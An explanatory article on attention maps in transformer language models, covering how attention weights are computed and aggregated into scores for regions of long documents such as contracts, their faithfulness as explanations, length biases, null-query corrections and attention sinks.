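# What attention maps show about how language models read long documents

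## What an attention map is

An attention map shows how strongly a language model draws on each part of a text while it processes another part. The model computes these strengths, called attention weights, for every word it produces, so anyone who can run the model on their own machine can record them and shade the document to match, with darker colour for larger weights. Researchers use these maps to find out which sections, paragraphs or table cells a model relies on when it answers a question about a long document, summarizes it or evaluates it.

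Contracts are a good example because they are long and most of the text is irrelevant to any one question. For *CUAD*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) had law students and lawyers mark up 510 commercial contracts, from a few pages to over a hundred pages long, for 41 kinds of information that lawyers look for when reviewing a contract. One kind is whether a party can end the contract without cause by giving notice and waiting a set period. On average, only about 0.25% of a contract is relevant to any one kind, or a quarter of a page in a hundred-page contract. *ContractEval* (2025) uses these contracts to test language models. Each model receives a whole contract with a question about each kind of information, and has to return the sentences that answer it.

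Suppose someone gives a model one of these contracts and asks when the parties can terminate it, and the model replies that either party may leave on sixty days' written notice. A heat map for that reply might be darkest over clause 14.2, headed "Termination", with a paler patch over the renewal clause and a dark spot on the first word of the document. That dark spot is an attention sink, a token that receives much attention regardless of its meaning. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) uses a typical method for making such a map. It averages the attention weights at the first token of the answer over the model's attention heads and groups them by stretch of text, giving one number each for the question, the instructions and each document.

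### Tokens, layers and heads

Before a language model processes the contract, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two steps inside each layer. In one, attention heads, parallel units that each have their own weights over the text, copy information from some positions to others. In the other, a feed-forward network works on each position separately. Both steps add their results to the vector already at that position, so each vector accumulates the results of successive layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into probabilities for the next token.

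In this design, attention is the only step that carries information from one token to another. If the model's answer depends on clause 14.2, at least one attention head must have moved information from that clause, which is why people look at the attention weights.

A model has many heads, arranged in layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation, with stacks of 6 layers and 8 heads per layer. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, has 16 layers of 32 heads (Dangal and Shakya, 2026, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*), which makes 512 heads, each with its own map of the contract.

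In every map from a model of this kind, a token attends only to itself and to earlier text. This restriction can have a large effect on accuracy. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 open models (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and 3, and Gemma 2, with up to 9 billion parameters) multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models averaged 69.3% when the passage came first, followed by the question and the answer options. They averaged 54.5% when the passage came last, about the same as with no passage. In that layout, the options came before the passage, so their tokens could not attend to it. Older BERT-type models, in which every token attends in both directions, showed almost no gap between the two layouts.

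This means that if the question comes before the contract in the prompt, the question's tokens give exactly zero weight to every clause. Only text after the contract, such as the answer, then has a useful attention map.

### Queries, keys and values

A head computes three vectors for each token, called the query, key and value, by multiplying the token's current vector by each of three matrices learned in training. The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the query as representing the information sought at a position, the key as representing the information available there, and the value as holding the content that the head passes on. These descriptions are aids to intuition, because nobody assigns the numbers a meaning and training determines what they do.

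Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole operation as one formula:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the query, key and value vectors of all the tokens, one token to a row, and *d* is the length of a query or key vector. The head multiplies a token's query with each key, number by number, and adds up the products. This sum, the dot product, is large when the query and key point the same way. Dot products of longer vectors tend to be larger, which would push the attention weights towards 0 or 1, so the head divides each one by √*d* to get a score. To keep a token from attending to later ones, the model sets their scores to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero in the next step. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing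 each result by their total. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

A made-up text of three tokens, *terminate*, *on* and *notice*, is enough to show the arithmetic. Take a head with *d* = 4, and let the query at *notice* be (1, 1, 1, 1). Let the keys of the three tokens be (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 1, −1). The dot products are 4, 0 and 2, and dividing by √4 gives 2, 0 and 1. Softmax turns these into 7.389, 1 and 2.718, which add up to 11.107, and then divides each by that total. Repeating the calculation at *on*, with a query of (1, 1, 0, 0), fills in the rest of the map:

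| Token whose attention is shown | to *terminate* | to *on* | to *notice* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *terminate* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *on* | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 1 |
| *notice* | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 1 |

If the value vectors are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the head's output at *notice* is 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 10) + 0.245 × (4, 4), or about (7.63, 1.88), most of which comes from *terminate*.

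Every row sums to 1, whatever the text. *Terminate* puts all its weight on itself because no other token is available to it. Even if nothing in a contract is useful to a head, the weights in each row must still sum to 1. A weight is therefore a share that depends on the other tokens, so the same clause can get a smaller weight in a longer contract without being any less relevant.

The table also grows quickly with document length. For a contract of 50,000 tokens, each head has about 1.25 billion weights. A single answer token has 50,000 weights per head, or more than 25 million across the 512 heads of Llama-3.2-1B. Making a heat map with one shade per clause means averaging or discarding nearly all of these weights, and different ways of averaging can produce different pictures.

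*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces how the computing resources needed for all these comparisons have pushed developers towards hybrid models, which combine attention layers with layers that carry a fixed-size running summary of the text. The summary layers keep no separate entry for each past token, so they have no comparable list of weights to draw. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), that model has 48 layers, and only one in four uses softmax attention. *ViRA* (2026), which draws heat maps over large photographs, could use only 8 of the 32 layers of Qwen3.5-9B. It has no maps for the proprietary models in the same comparison, because their developers do not expose the attention weights.

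### Three questions about one map

Someone looking at the dark patch over clause 14.2 may want to know three different things:

1. Where did the model attend?
2. Is that where the relevant text lies?
3. Did that text cause the answer?

An attention map shows where the model attended, at least for the chosen heads, layers and tokens. To find out whether the relevant text is there, a researcher has to compare the map with a second source, such as the lawyers' labels in CUAD. In the example, the patch is on the termination clause, which is the relevant text.

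Neither check shows that the model would have answered differently without the clause, since it may have got the answer elsewhere. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid one negotiated clause in each of three real contracts. They gave six models, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6, the surrounding text and a dispute that the clause would settle, then asked them to pick the clause's meaning from four options. The models were right 88% of the time, against 25% for guessing. When Arbel and Hoffman replaced the text of each contract with only its title, the models were still right 68% of the time. Removing the text did not lower accuracy for a law firm's fee agreement or a bottle supply contract.

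Arbel and Hoffman did not measure attention, but their result is directly relevant to attention maps. If the fee clause had been visible, the models might well have attended to it and answered correctly, but the answer could still have come from general knowledge of fee agreements.

How much this matters depends on the clause. In a larger set of 119 contracts, the models recovered 94% of the hidden clauses that followed the usual market or legal default and 60% of those that departed from it. (A model sorted the clauses, so the split is approximate.) Exact terms were even harder to recover. In the bottle contract, the models often worked out that the buyer had to pay, but no run that got this right also identified the price terms in the hidden clause. A correct "either party may terminate on notice" is therefore weak evidence that the model used clause 14.2. A correct and unusual notice period,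 such as 47 days, would be much stronger evidence, and finding it takes only the answer and the contract, not an attention map.

The second reason attention doesn't reliably show what influenced an answer is that the layers move information between tokens. By the middle layers, the vector at a token in clause 14.2 contains information that earlier heads copied from the definitions, the recitals or the previous clause. A head that attends to that token picks up this information along with the token's own. A definition on page 2 may also shape the answer through tokens that absorbed information from it in earlier layers, even if the answer's attention map shows no weight on page 2.

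Dangal and Shakya directly raised the attention weights on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24% in GPT-2, two Llama-3.2 models and OPT-1.3B, then measured whether the models predicted text better. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no effect, OPT-1.3B improved at some distances and worsened at others, and Llama-3.2-3B showed preliminary signs of harm. They concluded that these tokens contribute through the contents of their vectors and that how much attention they receive matters little. The result is only suggestive, because they confirmed the extra attention at a distance of five tokens but not at the 40 to 90 tokens where they report no effect. The study is part of a dispute, running since 2019, over whether attention weights explain a model's output.

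### Faithful and plausible

An attention map can look right without showing what caused the model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the standard terms for this distinction. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially the same definitions.

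An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) notes that an explanation based on high-dimensional feature vectors may be perfectly faithful, but no doctor could interpret it. A neat summary in ordinary language may satisfy the doctor but have nothing to do with the model's calculations. In the contract case, a printout of every number the model computed would be faithful but useless. The heat map over clause 14.2 is plausible, since a lawyer would look in the same place. If the model answered from its general knowledge of such contracts, though, the map is unfaithful as an account of why it gave that answer.

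Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking heat maps and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlighted words played no special part in any answer. So a map can be useful to people, and score well in a user study, without being faithful at all.

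They concluded from this that neither human ratings nor human labels can test faithfulness, because both measure agreement with what people expect. The same limit applies to the comparison with CUAD's labels. A close match shows that the model attended where a lawyer would, which makes the map plausible. It is also little help in explaining wrong answers, where the reader most needs to know what happened and where the model's basis may well differ from the lawyer's. This matters in practice because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on spurious correlations.

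Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a testable claim about which parts of the input mattered. If the claim is right, deleting the highlighted text should change the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that this test is unreliable for large language models, which may refuse to answer when text is missing or may rely on information learned in training. Some models still report a sentiment after every word expressing one has been removed. Herrewijnen and colleagues grant, however, that an unchanged answer can count against the explanation, since the answer evidently wasn't based on the highlighted words.

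Few maps would pass such a test every time. Jacovi and Goldberg expected any explanation simpler than the model to fail on some inputs, and they proposed grading faithfulness by task, by model and even by individual input. By that standard, a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

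## How attention weights become scores for parts of a document

An attention map of a long document reduces millions of attention weights to one score for each region, such as a clause. To compute these scores, researchers mark where each region begins and ends, choose which query tokens, layers and heads to include, and combine the selected weights. None of these steps has a standard setting, and each can change which region scores highest.

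### Marking the regions

*SAGE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores a document token by token, then groups the scores by sentence or section as needed. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) follows the document's structure and scores each chapter of a book or each message in a chat. *AttnComp* (Luo, Cao and Luo, 2025) scores 100-word passages from Wikipedia. It also scores the instruction at the top of the prompt, to see how much attention weight falls outside the passages.

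Tokenizing software can usually report which characters each token covers, so noting where clause 14.2 starts and ends in the file is enough to identify its tokens. Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, instead put a marker token in front of each section of a software bug report (steps to reproduce, actual behaviour, expected behaviour). Before that, a rule-based program removes error logs, side comments and links, which would otherwise count towards a section's score. Both steps change the text the model reads, so the map describes the cleaned and labelled report. The markers may also draw attention themselves, since Wang and colleagues point out that headers and formatting often do so whatever the question.

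### Choosing the query tokens

The most common choice is to measure attention from the question, which is placed after the document. The model computes this attention as it reads the prompt, so it doesn't have to generate any text.

Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, ranked search results this way, averaging over all the question's tokens. When they used only the question's last token, with Llama-3.1 8B, the results got worse. On two tasks where one passage can be enough, the average ranking score fell from 57.1 to 46.3 out of 100. On two tasks that need several passages, the share of relevant passages in the top five fell from 64.3% to 47.2%.

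The last token of the whole prompt is a better place to read attention weights, because the model predicts the first token of its reply from that position. Nguyen and Salim (2026) read the weights there in ten open models for *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They told each model that the user believed some claim, then asked whether the user believed it. In a chat model this token is usually formatting, and for the Llama 3 models it was a blank line after the header that opens the model's turn. Most replies contained some written reasoning before the final answer, so these weights show where the model attended before it began to reason, and it may have attended elsewhere by the time it answered.

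To study a particular statement, researchers use the tokens of the reply. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) average over the tokens of one generated sentence at a time, so each sentence gets its own map. It is easy to use the wrong row of weights, because a model chooses each token from the vector at the position before it. If the reply is "on sixty days' written notice", the weights that helped to produce "sixty" are in the row for "on", and those in the row for "sixty" helped to produce "days". Being off by one row hardly matters when averaging over a long sentence, but it can matter a great deal for a map of a single number.

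*InfoMem* (2026) gives Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a passage, a question and the correct answer, then scores the passage by the attention from the answer to the passage. Because the model doesn't generate the answer itself, the score can be high even for questions the model would have answered wrongly.

*Re³Rank* (2026) has a model write out its reasoning about a set of candidate documents and then uses that reasoning as the query tokens. *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens* (2025) describes a method that retrieves passages according to the attention they get from a model's reasoning. The paper tests how much the content of the reasoning matters by replacing it with 150 random words. The retrieved passages still improved results over ordinary step-by-step reasoning, though by less than the full method did. One possible explanation is that tokens placed after the question pick up information from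 it in earlier layers, whatever the words are. Another is that some passages attract attention from almost any later token.

### Choosing layers and heads

The simplest option is to average over all layers and heads, as Nirujan and colleagues do, and also Nguyen and Salim. The drawback is that a head that finds the termination clause counts no more than one that attends to the previous word or puts nearly all its weight on the first token. Suppose one head out of 512 gives clause 14.2 a share of 0.9 and the others give it 0.01 each. The average is 0.012, barely higher than it would be without the informative head.

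Researchers who use only some layers choose different ones. *InfoMem* uses the last layer. Luo and colleagues take heads from the 14th of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, after finding that certain heads in the middle layers gave the most weight to sentences labelled as evidence. Fu, Do and colleagues (2026) found in *AttentionRetriever* that the most accurate layers of Llama-3.2-3B were mostly in the second half.

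Fu and colleagues also found that the best layer depended on the step of the question. They used multi-step questions, such as finding the year of an event and then the population in that year. Earlier layers tended to favour the paragraph needed for the first step, and later layers ranked the paragraphs for the steps that depended on it higher. If a contract question depends on a definition and then on a clause that uses the defined term, a map from an earlier layer might therefore be darkest over the definition and a map from a later layer darkest over the clause.

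Zhang and colleagues keep the 16 heads (32 for a 70-billion-parameter model) that gave the most weight to relevant passages in a small labelled sample. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, also lower a head's score for attention to irrelevant passages. When they ranked the heads of Llama-3.1 8B by each method, only three heads appeared in both top-eight lists. Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep all the heads but learn a coefficient for each. Selected heads generally find relevant passages better than the average of all heads does, but a map of "the retrieval heads" still depends on how the researchers chose them.

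### Combining the weights

Luo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use the same basic formula, which Zhang and colleagues call the QRscore. For one head, let $a_{ij}$ be the attention weight from query token $i$ to document token $j$, let $Q$ be the set of query tokens and let $R$ be the region:

$$s(R)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i\in Q}\sum_{j\in R}a_{ij}$$

A region's score is the total attention weight that each question token places on it, averaged over the question tokens. This is the region's share of the question's attention. Zhang and colleagues average this score over their selected heads, and averaging the weights across heads first would give the same number.

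Luo and colleagues rank the passages by their share of the attention weight and keep them from the top down until the kept passages and the instruction together account for 95% of the weight. They therefore keep fewer passages when the weight is concentrated than when it is spread out.

Fu and colleagues use the largest weight in a paragraph. With $H$ heads in a layer, the score is

$$m(R)=\max_{i\in Q,\;j\in R}\left(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}a^{(h)}_{ij}\right)$$

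They first average the heads, then take the strongest link between any question token and any token in the paragraph. The order matters here because, with averaging first, a token needs moderate weight from many heads or very large weight from a few to score high. Since only the strongest link counts, a single word can determine the score of a whole paragraph. *InfoMem* tests a version that finds the strongest link for each answer token and averages those maxima, so that no single answer token determines the score.

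Nirujan and colleagues wanted to know how the sections of a bug report attend to one another, so they use one section as the query tokens and another as the region. With $A_{ij}$ as the weight averaged over all layers and heads, the attention from section $S$ to section $T$ is

$$\mathrm{Attn}(S\to T)=\frac{1}{|S|\,|T|}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in T}A_{ij}$$

If $S$ has 10 tokens, $T$ has 20, and each token in $S$ puts 0.4 of its weight on $T$, the double sum is 4 and the score is 4/200, or 0.02. This is the earlier summed score divided by the length of $T$, so it is the mean weight per token in $T$. Setting $T$ equal to $S$ gives the attention within a section.

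The five models in that study, including BERT and RoBERTa, attend in both directions. But in a model like Llama, tokens attend only to earlier text, so the score from $S$ to $T$ is zero whenever $T$ comes later, and the score within a section includes zeros for nearly half of its pairs of tokens.

All three formulas treat a weight as if it measured how much a token contributed. Researchers have tried to correct for this with attention rollout, which multiplies maps across layers, and value norms, which account for the size of the vectors a head copies.

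### Long regions and short regions

An invented contract shows how much the formula matters. It has a first token that acts as an attention sink, a header, a set of definitions and a termination clause. Someone asks when the parties can terminate, and the question's attention divides as follows (ignoring the weight that question tokens put on each other):

| Region | Tokens | Summed weight | Mean weight per token |
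|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Header | 50 | 0.05 | 0.0010 |
| Definitions | 400 | 0.28 | 0.0007 |
| Termination clause | 50 | 0.17 | 0.0034 |

If we exclude the first token, the definitions have the highest sum, but only because there are so many of them. The termination clause has the highest mean, at 0.0034 against 0.0007, and the header also has a higher mean than the definitions.

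The mean has the opposite weakness. A two-word heading that draws some attention because of its formatting can outrank every clause in the contract.

These totals don't determine the maximum. If the clause's weight is spread evenly, each of its tokens has a weight of 0.0034, so a single defined term with a weight of 0.004 would rank the definitions first. The maximum also has a length bias, because a long region has more tokens that might have a large weight.

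Region boundaries can also change which region has the highest sum. If someone splits the definitions into four entries of 100 tokens, each with a sum of 0.07, the termination clause has the highest sum, although no attention weight has changed.

The sum can still favor long regions. Chen and colleagues thought it avoided this problem because the weights from each question token add up to 1, but that only limits the total for all regions together, not the share a long region can take. *LBR* (2026), a study of language models that recommend products, found that the total attention on an item tended to rise with the length of its description. It corrects for this inside the model by lowering the scores of tokens in long descriptions before the softmax. This changes the model's attention as well as the map, so the method would be unsuitable for studying what an unmodified model does.

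Tran and colleagues tested the bias in document ranking. From BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks, they took over 4,000 examples in which the relevant document was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. With all heads, the relevant document got the higher summed score in 27% of examples for Mistral 7B and 31% for Llama-3.1 8B, compared with 50% expected by chance. With their eight selected heads, the figures were 56% and 58%. They suggest that selection filters out heads that respond mainly to length. The test had no comparison group of equally long documents, so some of the errors may have come from irrelevant documents that were hard to tell apart from the relevant one. Still, worse-than-chance results on short relevant documents are hard to explain without an effect of length.

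Nguyen and Salim found that a false claim received a larger share of a model's attention when the model went on to answer wrongly. Longer claims would also receive a larger share, so the researchers controlled for length with a regression that included the claim's number of tokens. This reduced the difference from about 0.022 to 0.015 in Qwen 3.5 27B and barely changed it in Llama 3.1 8B. The difference was statistically significant in the same nine of the ten models with and without the control.

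Length also causes a problem when a model reads a document in separate chunks. Wang and colleagues pair each chunk with the question, and the total attention weight is the same for every chunk, so tokens in a short chunk get more each. If the weight were spread evenly, each token would get 0.0005 in a 2,000-token chunk and 0.002 in a final chunk of 500. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues multiply each token's score by the chunk's length divided by the standard length. For the final chunk, this means multiplying by a quarter, which brings 0.002 down to 0.0005. *ColBERT-Att* (2026), a search method that uses attention weights, likewise scales down the high weights that tokens get in short documents.

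Correcting for chunk length doesn't make the chunks fully comparable, because each question token's attention weights sum to one even when a chunk contains nothing relevant. Some of the surplus weight goes to the attention sink. Luo and colleagues gave a model sets of 20 passages from progressively lower in a list of search results, and the weight on the first token rose as the passages became less relevant. In their untrained system, though, irrelevant passages still got fairly high scores when nothing relevant was available, and they had to train the attention layer to move that weight to the instruction.

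### Subtracting a null query

Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy for biases that are present whatever the question. They run the model a second time on the same documents with a null query, a question without content, for which they use "N/A". Any attention that the documents get from "N/A" can't be due to what somebody asked, so they subtract it. In the invented contract, suppose the null query gives these shares:

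| Region | Real question | "N/A" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Header | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Definitions | 0.28 | 0.27 | +0.01 |
| Termination clause | 0.17 | 0.07 | +0.10 |

The definitions get about as much attention from "N/A" as from the real question, so they lose their lead. The termination clause now scores 0.10 and the definitions 0.01, even without dividing by length.

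The shares in each column sum to 1, so the differences between the columns sum to zero. A negative score means only that a region got less weight from the actual query than from the null query. Because the differences are not shares of a total, a cut-off such as "keep 95% of the weight" no longer makes sense.

The scores also depend on how the researcher treats the sink. If the researcher drops the first token and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1 before subtracting, the definitions fall by 0.115, from 0.675 with the null query to 0.56 with the real one. Without rescaling, they rise by 0.01. The clause ranks first either way, but on a colour scale with blue for negative and red for positive, the definitions would be blue with rescaling and red without it.

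Chen and colleagues do this subtraction for each token. They then discard tokens that score more than two standard deviations below their document's average, and add up the remaining scores in each document. Most of the discarded tokens, such as punctuation, receive strong attention from "N/A". Because the question comes last in the prompt, the model can reuse its stored keys and values for the documents, so the second run adds only about 30% to the computation.

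The null-query scores show which parts of the input attract attention when no question is asked. In both Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1 8B, Chen and colleagues found more weight on documents at the beginning and end of the input than on those in the middle. Within documents, titles, names and punctuation received more weight than other text.

Removing the subtraction lowered Llama-3.1 8B's average ranking score from 57.1 to 50.0 on the two single-passage tasks and from 64.3 to 58.2 on the two multi-passage tasks. The subtraction also reduced the length bias that Tran and colleagues measured. With all heads, the short relevant document beat the longest irrelevant one 57% of the time in Mistral and 59% in Llama, roughly double the earlier rates. With their selected heads, the rates rose to 72% and 69%, so the relevant document still lost more than a quarter of the time even with both corrections.

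A null query such as "N/A" shares no words with a contract, so it can't remove a bias that depends on the question's wording. *ReAttn* (2026) reports that tokens which also appear in the question get disproportionate attention. If the question is "When can the parties terminate?", nearly every clause would get extra attention because it contains "parties". *ReAttn* reduces the weight of words that appear in many of the candidate documents and keeps more of the weight of rare ones, so "parties" would count for less than "terminate". Chen and colleagues blamed the same bias for their method's poor results on DBPedia-Entity, a search benchmark where many irrelevant documents repeat words from the query.

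Wang and colleagues subtract the scores from a contrasting query. They tried a fixed baseline prompt and also another real question about the same document, chosen to be as different as possible from the original question. A real question should cancel more of the attention that passages receive from any sensible question. But the two questions may depend on the same passage. If a lawyer asks about termination and the contrasting question is about unpaid fees, a clause that allows termination for unpaid fees could score too low.

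### Getting access to the weights

Even with an open model, the attention weights may be unavailable, because fast attention code such as FlashAttention computes each head's output without storing the full table of weights. Nguyen and Salim ran all ten of their models with slower code that stores the table. Chen and colleagues noted in 2024 that vLLM, a popular program for running models quickly, had no interface for reading attention weights.

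Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid this by keeping the vectors that enter each layer and recomputing only the rows of weights they need. For Llama-3.1-8B on one GPU, the method took less than half as long as the model's ordinary pass through the text, so speed is not a serious obstacle for someone willing to write the code.

Memory is a bigger problem for the whole map, because the map's size grows with the square of the document's length. For a 50,000-token contract, the full tables of Llama-3.2-1B would take about 2.6 terabytes at two bytes per cell, counting the zeros for later tokens. A question of 20 tokens needs only 20 rows per head, or about one gigabyte in all, and a program that adds up each region's weights as it goes needs far less. This is one reason researchers who study long documents mostly report attention from the question or the answer, and seldom report it between all pairs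 of sections.

Documents that exceed a model's input limit require a further compromise. Wang and colleagues split the document into chunks that fit, but the model reads each chunk separately, so it can't use a definition in the first chunk when it reads a termination clause in the fifth. Fu and colleagues keep the document whole and approximate the attention by computing only part of it. In both cases, the attention map comes from a different computation than a full reading of the document.

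Outsiders can't compute attention maps for closed models. Tran and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used only open models because their methods need the weights of every layer and head, although Chen and colleagues point out that a vendor could apply their method to its own model. Outsiders can instead run an open model on the same text. Wang and colleagues designed their method this way, using a small local model to pick out passages for a larger model that writes the answer. Nirujan and colleagues studied errors in summaries written by Llama 3.2 but took their attention maps from BERT-type models. Such a map shows where the substitute model attended, and the model that wrote the answer or summary may have attended somewhere else.

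## Why a large weight can mean a small contribution

In the models that researchers have measured, the vectors a head copies differ in length and can hold information about tokens other than their own. The region scores described so far do not account for this, because they treat a token with twice the attention weight as contributing twice as much. The first token of a document often has a large weight but adds almost nothing, because its value vector is very short. After a few layers, the vector at a full stop may hold a number from the middle of the sentence.

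### Weight times vector length

After a head adds up its weighted value vectors, another learned matrix, the output matrix, converts the sum into the form that the layer adds to the token's existing vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rearranged these steps so that each token has a single transformed vector, $f(x_j)$:

$$y_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

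Here $x_j$ is the vector at token $j$ as it enters the head, $W^V$ and $b^V$ are the matrix and constant that produce its value vector, $W^O$ is the output matrix, and $y_i$ is the head's output at token $i$. Token $j$ contributes $a_{ij}f(x_j)$ to $y_i$. Kobayashi and colleagues measure that contribution by its norm (its length), which is the attention weight $a_{ij}$ times the norm of $f(x_j)$.

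*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) gives an example of how much vector length can matter. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice what a head would get by putting its whole weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. The token that contributed more would look paler on a heat map of the weights.

The same pattern appears in GPT-2, where many tokens that receive very little attention have long value vectors that dominate the sum. A GPT-2 model trained in the usual way performed almost identically to one trained with every value vector rescaled to the same length. So it may be possible to make attention weights easier to interpret with little loss in performance, although the comparison used only one benchmark.

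Kobayashi and colleagues applied their measure to BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. Within a typical head, the lengths of the transformed vectors varied by about 22% around their average. For most words, length had almost no relationship to attention weight (a rank correlation of −0.06). For the separator token that BERT puts after each paragraph, the correlation was −0.69, so its vectors tended to be shortest in the heads that gave it the most weight, and the large weights and short vectors largely cancelled out. Commas and full stops showed a weaker version of the same pattern, at −0.25. The measured contributions of separators and punctuation were generally small, even though these tokens received some of the largest attention weights in the text.

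BERT's vectors were also shorter for common words than for rare ones. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between rank and attention weight. A map of weights alone therefore doesn't show much of how the model discounts words such as "the". Kobayashi and colleagues also found that, in a German-to-English translation model, words could be matched to their translations more accurately using contribution lengths than using weights.

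A researcher can apply this measure to a clause by replacing each weight $a_{ij}$ in the region score with $a_{ij}\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$. The scores then no longer sum to 1, and they are still biased towards long regions.

Measuring a contribution by its length also ignores its direction. Suppose three tokens contribute (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1). The first two contributions are the longest, but they cancel, so the head's output equals the third token's contribution. Later layers may also not use a long vector. Length is most useful for finding heavily weighted tokens that added little, because a contribution of nearly zero length can't have changed the output much in any direction.

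### The first token

In models that read from left to right, the token with the most weight and least contribution is usually the first. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured its share in the smallest GPT-2 model. They used 300 ordinary sentences, maths problems and pieces of code, each cut to 40 tokens. In layers 4 to 11 of the model's 12, tokens in the second half of the text gave the first token 0.563 of their attention weight on average. (Tokens near the start have few others to attend to, which would have inflated the figure.)

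In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted how many attention heads in three Llama 3.1 models give the first token at least 0.8 of their weight on average. The share was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. Their introduction describes the 78% figure as almost 80% of the attention, but it is the share of heads.

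*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found sinks in 99% of the heads of Llama 3 8B, using a lower threshold of 0.3 and texts of 64 tokens. With random tokens instead of text, the figure was still 91%, so the sink hardly depends on what the text means. The paper also found that the share of heads with a sink tends to fall as the input gets longer. Figures from such short texts may therefore overstate the effect in a 50,000-token contract.

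Gu and colleagues also found that, from about the second layer of Llama 3 8B onwards, the first token's own vector is far longer than those of other tokens, but its keys and values are much shorter than average. The first token still gets a large weight because its keys point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

The long vector and the sink seem to arise together. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token stays low in the initial layers, then jumps around layer 2, at the same point as the length of that token's vector. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the extreme values in such vectors to one layer, where they appear abruptly. The matching timing suggests that the long vector triggers the sink, but doesn't prove it.

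Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that has two modes. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the marker at the beginning of the text, which acts as a sink. Of the value vectors they plotted, the apostrophe's was the longest and the marker's was the shortest. The head therefore makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere, although its weights sum to 1 in both cases.

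### Why sinks form

The most common explanation is that a sink receives attention that a head doesn't need to put elsewhere. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proved that some tasks require a sink. In the paper's artificial task, the first token has no content, one later token is a trigger, and the rest hold random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first. At every other token, it must output zero.

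Suppose that, at a position where the output should be zero, a one-layer model puts much of its attention weight on ordinary tokens. Ran-Milo shows that the value vectors of those tokens would have to be close to zero. But the model needs the same vectors at the trigger, where it has to average their content. To be accurate in both cases, it must put nearly all its weight on the first token whenever there is no trigger. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer, at one position.

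The model needs a sink for this task because softmax forces the attention weights to sum to 1. Ran-Milo proved that a model can solve the same task without a sink if it uses ReLU attention, which turns negative scores into zeros and doesn't require the weights to sum to a fixed total. The small models he trained with each kind of attention behaved as predicted.

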